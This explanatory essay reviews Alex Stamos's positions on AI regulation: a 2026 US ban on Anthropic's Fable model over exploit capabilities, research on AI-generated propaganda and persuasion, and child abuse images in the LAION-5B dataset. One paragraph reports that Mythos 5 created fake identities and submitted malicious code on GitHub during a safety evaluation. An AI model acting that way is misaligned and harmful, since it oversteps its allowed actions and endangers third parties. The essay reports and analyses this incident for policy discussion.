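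Stamos's technical case depends on the difference between a *proof of concept*, which shows that a flaw is real, and an *exploit chain*, which combines several exploits into a complete attack. Defenders need proofs of concept to understand a flaw and check that a patch works. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he said that Fable could produce proofs of concept, but that only the Mythos models could turn them into fully autonomous attacks. He also said that nobody could give Fable the whole Linux kernel and ask for all its bugs, and that Amazon had not claimed otherwise.

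This is a good argument against an emergency ban, but Fable may still have been more dangerous than its rivals. Amazon's tests showed only what one group of researchers had managed, and determined attackers might have got further. Fable had the same underlying abilities as Mythos, so a complete failure of its safeguards would have been more dangerous than the same failure in a weaker model. The government could reasonably have worried about that, though it never explained why the danger required cutting off defenders without warning.

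Stamos suggested that officials might have made the decision because they panicked about something they didn't fully understand, or because they wanted to punish a company they disliked. The second explanation was plausible, since the Defense Department had already designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which suggests officials were worried about more than one company.

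He thought the dispute might end in court. Instead, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos in late June, then lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test models before release, and promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of failures in a model's safeguards. Lutnick credited two weeks of work with Anthropic, and there is no public evidence that the open letter changed his mind.

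### Should governments limit the strongest models?

Stamos objected most to the lack of a written standard. He told Hendrix that when the US aviation regulator grounds a Boeing plane, Boeing knows why and what it has to fix, but Anthropic had no idea how to get its model back. He also feared that foreign customers would stop relying on American AI if Washington could switch it off on a Friday afternoon. If the government had pulled the more widely used Opus 4.8, he said, company systems around the world would have failed, because few firms have tested switching to another model.

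Stamos and the other signatories wanted any future rules to be based on scientific tests and a democratic process, with time for companies to fix problems. For now, he would restrict only models' ability to create full, usable exploit chains. A ban on finding bugs would cripple any model that writes code, and attackers can already find bugs cheaply. Regulators would have to keep repeating the tests, because a model that writes one part of an attack today may write the whole of it after an update or when someone connects it to other tools.

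He doesn't expect even this rule to be useful for long. He said in June that Chinese open-weight models would be well past Mythos within a year, and that rules for American developers would then do little to stop attackers. He would rather regulate consumer uses of AI first. He made a similar argument to Congress in 2023, saying "the AI genie is out of the bottle" and calling it a mistake to treat a few large American companies as chokepoints, partly because large numbers of open-source developers could compete with them.

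That part is now outdated, by his own account. In 2026 he told Hendrix that only three American companies and four or five Chinese labs were seriously competing, because building such a model costs billions of dollars. A technology with so few producers does have chokepoints, but about half of them are in China, so Washington would need Chinese cooperation to limit the models themselves effectively.

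The best case for limiting frontier models is that even a short delay helps. Cairncross said in September that governments were "buying time". Stamos says defenders are racing to fix flaws before open-weight models catch up, and he praises Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave only vetted defenders early access to Mythos. The organisations behind the August letter wanted more programmes like it. So Stamos accepts some restrictions in practice, provided that defenders get access and the rules are clear. But Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that restricting advanced AI does not reduce cyber risk, because policy binds defenders and not attackers.

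Frontier models can also cause harm without a criminal user. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, during a July evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic called the model's behaviour severe. This incident and the Hugging Face break-in the same month are reasons to set rules for how companies test their strongest models. Such rules would be useful even if Chinese developers ignored them.

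Open-weight models are harder to limit. A government could require developers to test for dangerous abilities before they publish one, but American law would not bind a Chinese lab. However, Stamos expects many people to run the largest Chinese models in American data centres. American law could require those providers to watch for attacks and close the accounts responsible. This rule would cover many amateurs, though not gangs with their own servers.

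## What did Stamos and the Stanford Internet Observatory find about AI propaganda and child abuse material?

In November 2023, his last month as director of the SIO, Stamos warned a Senate forum on elections that generative AI would make propaganda much cheaper (*Written Statement of Alex Stamos*, 2023). He wrote that one person with free tools could now produce 100,000 pieces of English-language propaganda, which had once taken a team of 20 to 40 people in Russia or China.

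He also expected propaganda to become harder to detect. Investigators often find networks of fake accounts because the accounts keep posting the same text, and a language model can word every post differently. Fake personas might also soon hold conversations with voters. Politicians could dismiss a genuine recording as an AI fake, a problem known as the "liar's dividend". But Stamos told the senators not to exaggerate these risks or use them as a reason to restrict basic AI research.

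He said social media platforms and AI developers would have to do much of the work, by tracking where content came from and cooperating to detect fakes. He asked Congress to make large platforms share public posts and viewing figures with outside researchers, and to fund free detection tools. He wanted companies that labelled or removed fakes in good faith to be protected from lawsuits. He also wanted ordinary people to be able to sue for libel over realistic AI images that damaged their reputations, and generative AI to be banned from regulated political ads.

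One of Stamos's requests, reflecting the censorship accusations against the SIO, was for a law against officials pressing platforms to remove citizens' legal posts. It would also let law enforcement give platforms evidence of foreign campaigns, and would recognise researchers' free speech rights.

Labels on AI-generated messages may help less than Stamos hoped. They still tell readers something they may want to know, but they don't seem to protect readers from being persuaded, according to *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026).

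### The propaganda experiment

Stamos's statement relied partly on an experiment he had run with four colleagues. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), they surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out. They started with six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert Russian or Iranian campaigns. One claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall.

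For each topic, the researchers gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, a sentence or two containing the article's main point. They added three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects as examples of style, and had the model write three new articles. Each respondent then read articles on two of the six topics, some by the original propagandists and some by GPT-3, and rated the main claim of each. As a baseline, respondents also rated the claims on the other four topics without reading articles about them.

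| What respondents read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, unselected | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without the two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from prompts edited by a fluent English speaker | 46.4% |
| Edited prompts, and only the best of three articles on each topic | 52.7% |

So GPT-3 was nearly as persuasive as the real propagandists, and with a little human help it was just as persuasive. The last figure is probably too high. The researchers used the survey results to choose the best articles, which favours articles that did well by luck, and the original propaganda had no such advantage. A propagandist would also have to test the articles on readers before knowing which to use.

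The experiment measured agreement once, right after people read an article the survey gave them. It can't show whether they still agreed a week later, whether they would have opened the article on their own, or whether it would have changed anyone's vote. Goldstein and colleagues pointed out that real campaigns might have a larger effect, because AI lets them show people many articles making the same claim in different words.

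The experiment also didn't measure how much labour AI saves, which was Stamos's main point to the Senate. Better evidence on that comes from DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia. The site copied articles from other outlets until 20 September 2023, when it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them with a political slant. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) could date the change because the site had accidentally published some of the model's notes about its instructions. After the change, the site published about 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier earlier period. In a survey of 880 Americans, the AI-written articles on Ukraine were about as persuasive as the copied ones, and readers found the site equally credible.

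This supports Stamos's warning, though a 2.4-fold increase in output is much smaller than one person replacing 20 to 40. The operators may also have cut staff, but outsiders don't know. They may have changed other things at the same time. Most of the AI articles seem to have served as background that made the site look real. Its successes were a few carefully invented stories, such as one repeated by members of Congress about Ukraine's president buying yachts.

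### Chatbots that argue

GPT-3 is now very old, but the larger change since 2021 is that researchers have started testing conversations with language models. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British participants discuss political issues with 19 models. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and the difference was 52% for GPT-4.5. The models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

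Stamos had told the Senate to expect more refined targeting of propaganda. In these experiments, tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point to its persuasive effect. Extra training mattered more. It made a small open-weight model at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, so a propagandist doesn't need a frontier model.

AI can now persuade people better than expert humans can. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. The AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. Its main advantage seems to have been volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half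 to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A campaign might still find such a short-lived effect useful just before an election.

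Changing what people do seems to be a separate matter from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that chatting with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in a second. But the approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. This is another reason for caution about the GPT-3 experiment, which measured only opinions.

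The results are mixed. PsyPost (2026) reported on trials in which personalised messages and interactive chats changed attitudes no more than a single generic message did. Participants in the studies by Hackenburg's teams were also paid, whereas someone scrolling through a phone has little reason to spend ten minutes arguing about policy with a stranger's chatbot. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that the effect of a message depends on how many people see it as well as how convincing it is.

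### What happened in the 2024 elections

The 2024 elections were the first big test of the warnings, and *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues that the feared effects did not appear. Meta said that less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers handled around that year's elections was AI-generated. In the United States, the News Literacy Project found that the share was about 6% in the examples it collected. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election. In India, fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages contained AI-generated content.

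Simon and Altay think voters' limited attention was the main obstacle. Voters already see more political material than they can take in, and people who want false stories could find plenty before AI. Anyone can put a misleading caption on an old photograph. Much of what people made with AI, such as pictures of Jesus made of shrimps, was also too silly to persuade anyone. They cite an analysis of 91,452 misleading posts on X, in which AI-generated falsehoods were more likely than others to be about entertainment.

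The best-known counterexample is Slovakia, one of the cases Stamos mentioned to the Senate. Two days before the 2023 election, a fake recording that seemed to show the pro-European candidate committing electoral fraud went viral, and the pro-Russian candidate won. But many Slovaks already distrusted their institutions or sympathised with Russia, so it is hard to say whether the recording changed the result.

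These counts mostly cover fakes that somebody noticed. A crude deepfake is fairly easy to spot, but a well-written article by a language model looks like any other article. DC Weekly revealed its use of a model by publishing the model's notes, which a more careful site would not have done. The low figures are therefore good evidence against large numbers of deepfakes, but weaker evidence about the easily produced text that most worried Stamos. Simon and Altay accept that the data are poor and conclude that AI had no strong, measurable effect on the elections, but they don't rule out subtler ones.

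Stamos's forecast about cost and volume looks reasonable, and he had not predicted that AI would decide an election. In September 2024, American intelligence agencies said AI was speeding up parts of foreign influence operations but had not revolutionised them. His proposed ban on generative AI in political ads looks worse in hindsight. Indian campaigns used AI partly to translate their messages in a country with more than 22 languages. Such a ban would stop an American candidate from using AI to translate an ad into Spanish.

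By June 2026 Stamos seemed more worried about other uses of AI than about propaganda. He didn't mention propaganda when he told Hendrix which uses were hurting people most. The interview was about the ban on Fable 5, so the omission may not mean much. But he had already told the Senate in 2023 that the most damaging abuses of generative AI were those aimed at individuals, such as fake nudes.

### Child abuse images in a training set

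Stamos ran the SIO when it published its first study of AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in June 2023, but he did not co-write it. The study, *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023), was a joint project between the SIO, where David Thiel was chief technologist, and the child safety non-profit Thorn. It warned that people were already using open-source image models to produce abuse material, and that images indistinguishable from photographs would soon be common.

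As of June 2023, photorealistic AI images were still rare, making up less than 1% of the abuse files shared in a sample of online communities dedicated to child abuse (Thorn, 2024). The study warned about where the technology was heading and covered ways to limit the harm.

The second study, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), came out on 20 December 2023, after Stamos had left. Thiel, its only listed author, had begun work in September, while Stamos was still director, after someone else in the field suspected that a public dataset contained abuse images. The dataset, LAION-5B, is a list of more than five billion links to images on the web, with captions. Developers had used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator.

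The researchers searched it without looking at any abuse images. Their main tool was Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which turns a picture into a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. They also searched for exact copies of known files. To find previously unidentified abuse images, they looked for pictures similar to the ones already matched and used software that estimates what a picture contains. Child protection organisations then checked the results, and the researchers reported the links so the images could be taken down.

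PhotoDNA found 3,226 suspected images, according to Gizmodo, and outside organisations confirmed many of them. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives the confirmed number as at least 1,008. Even the higher figure is less than one in a million of the dataset's images, so the suspected images may have had little effect on what the models could produce. PBS reported that the Stanford group thought they probably had some influence, and that using them compounded the abuse of real victims. The study scanned only this dataset, so others may have the same problem.

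LAION, the non-profit that made the dataset, took it offline the day before the report was published, after seeing an advance copy. It said it would make sure its datasets were safe before republishing them. It could have acted sooner. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reported that developers had been pointing out some of the images in online forums since April. An article reproduced in the AI Incident Database says that LAION's leaders had discussed in public chats that they might have collected such material.

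The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* recommends that developers check future datasets against lists of known abuse images. This is easy to defend because the tools already exist and nobody has a legitimate use for the images. But it came too late for models already released. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection said of an older version of Stable Diffusion, "We can't take that back", because many people had copies on their own computers. Stability AI, which took over Stable Diffusion's development, told reporters that it hosted only filtered versions, according to Fortune (2023).

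Even filtering before training has limits. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses* (2025) tested methods that go beyond deleting known abuse images and try to keep a whole concept out of a model. The methods gave limited protection when a company kept control of the model and none when anyone could download it. They also made the models worse at producing innocent pictures of children.

Stamos discussed the problem with Thiel and Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher at the SIO, on Moderated Content, the podcast he hosted with the Stanford legal scholar Evelyn Douek. Stanford Law School's *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM* describes the episode, which followed the LAION study. Some of the usual trust and safety methods, which are meant to prevent abuse on online services, fall short for AI. A social network can compare each uploaded photo with fingerprints of known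 abuse images, but a newly generated picture won't match any of them. An AI company therefore has to refuse the request or check the picture before the user sees it. Neither safeguard works when people run the model at home, which Pfefferkorn wrote they could easily do on consumer hardware.

### Nudifier apps and companion chatbots

In 2026 Stamos argued that governments should regulate consumer uses of AI first, because most of the harm was happening there. He told Hendrix that he was thinking of "nudifier" apps, which turn ordinary photos of people into fake nudes, and of people who fall in love with chatbots or develop delusions while using them. He also said regulation was "totally appropriate" in the case of a chatbot that is designed to be addictive and encourages a teenager to commit suicide.

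If lawmakers didn't regulate these products, Stamos wanted them to at least make companies liable for the harm, under rules better suited to AI than those of the social media era. American law largely protects social networks from lawsuits over what their users post. A company that designs a chatbot to keep teenagers talking has a weaker claim to that protection, because its own product writes the messages.

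He has good reason to start with the companies that sell these products. Many of them build on open-weight models with few safeguards, so rules for the big AI laboratories would miss them. A nudifier app also has an obvious purpose, so its owner can hardly claim to be surprised by how customers use it, while someone who releases a general image model could claim that more plausibly.

But the SIO's own research suggests that some of the harm starts before there is any consumer product. The makers of LAION-5B included abuse images in the dataset, and developers trained models on it. A rule for apps would not have covered either decision, and it would not cover a person who runs one of those models at home. Existing law may already apply to earlier stages than Stamos's proposal does. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) found that independent developers,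 researchers and company representatives responsible for a model may face criminal consequences when a user generates abuse material with it. Their liability can depend on the model's intended purpose and on how they moderate its use.

Stamos could reply that regulating developers won't undo the release of models that are already public, and that filtering does little for open-weight ones. This is fair for most of the harms he lists, especially those from chatbots, where a company runs the service and can change it. It is less convincing for training data. Checking a dataset against known abuse images costs little compared with training a model on it, and lawmakers could require it before they have dealt with the apps.
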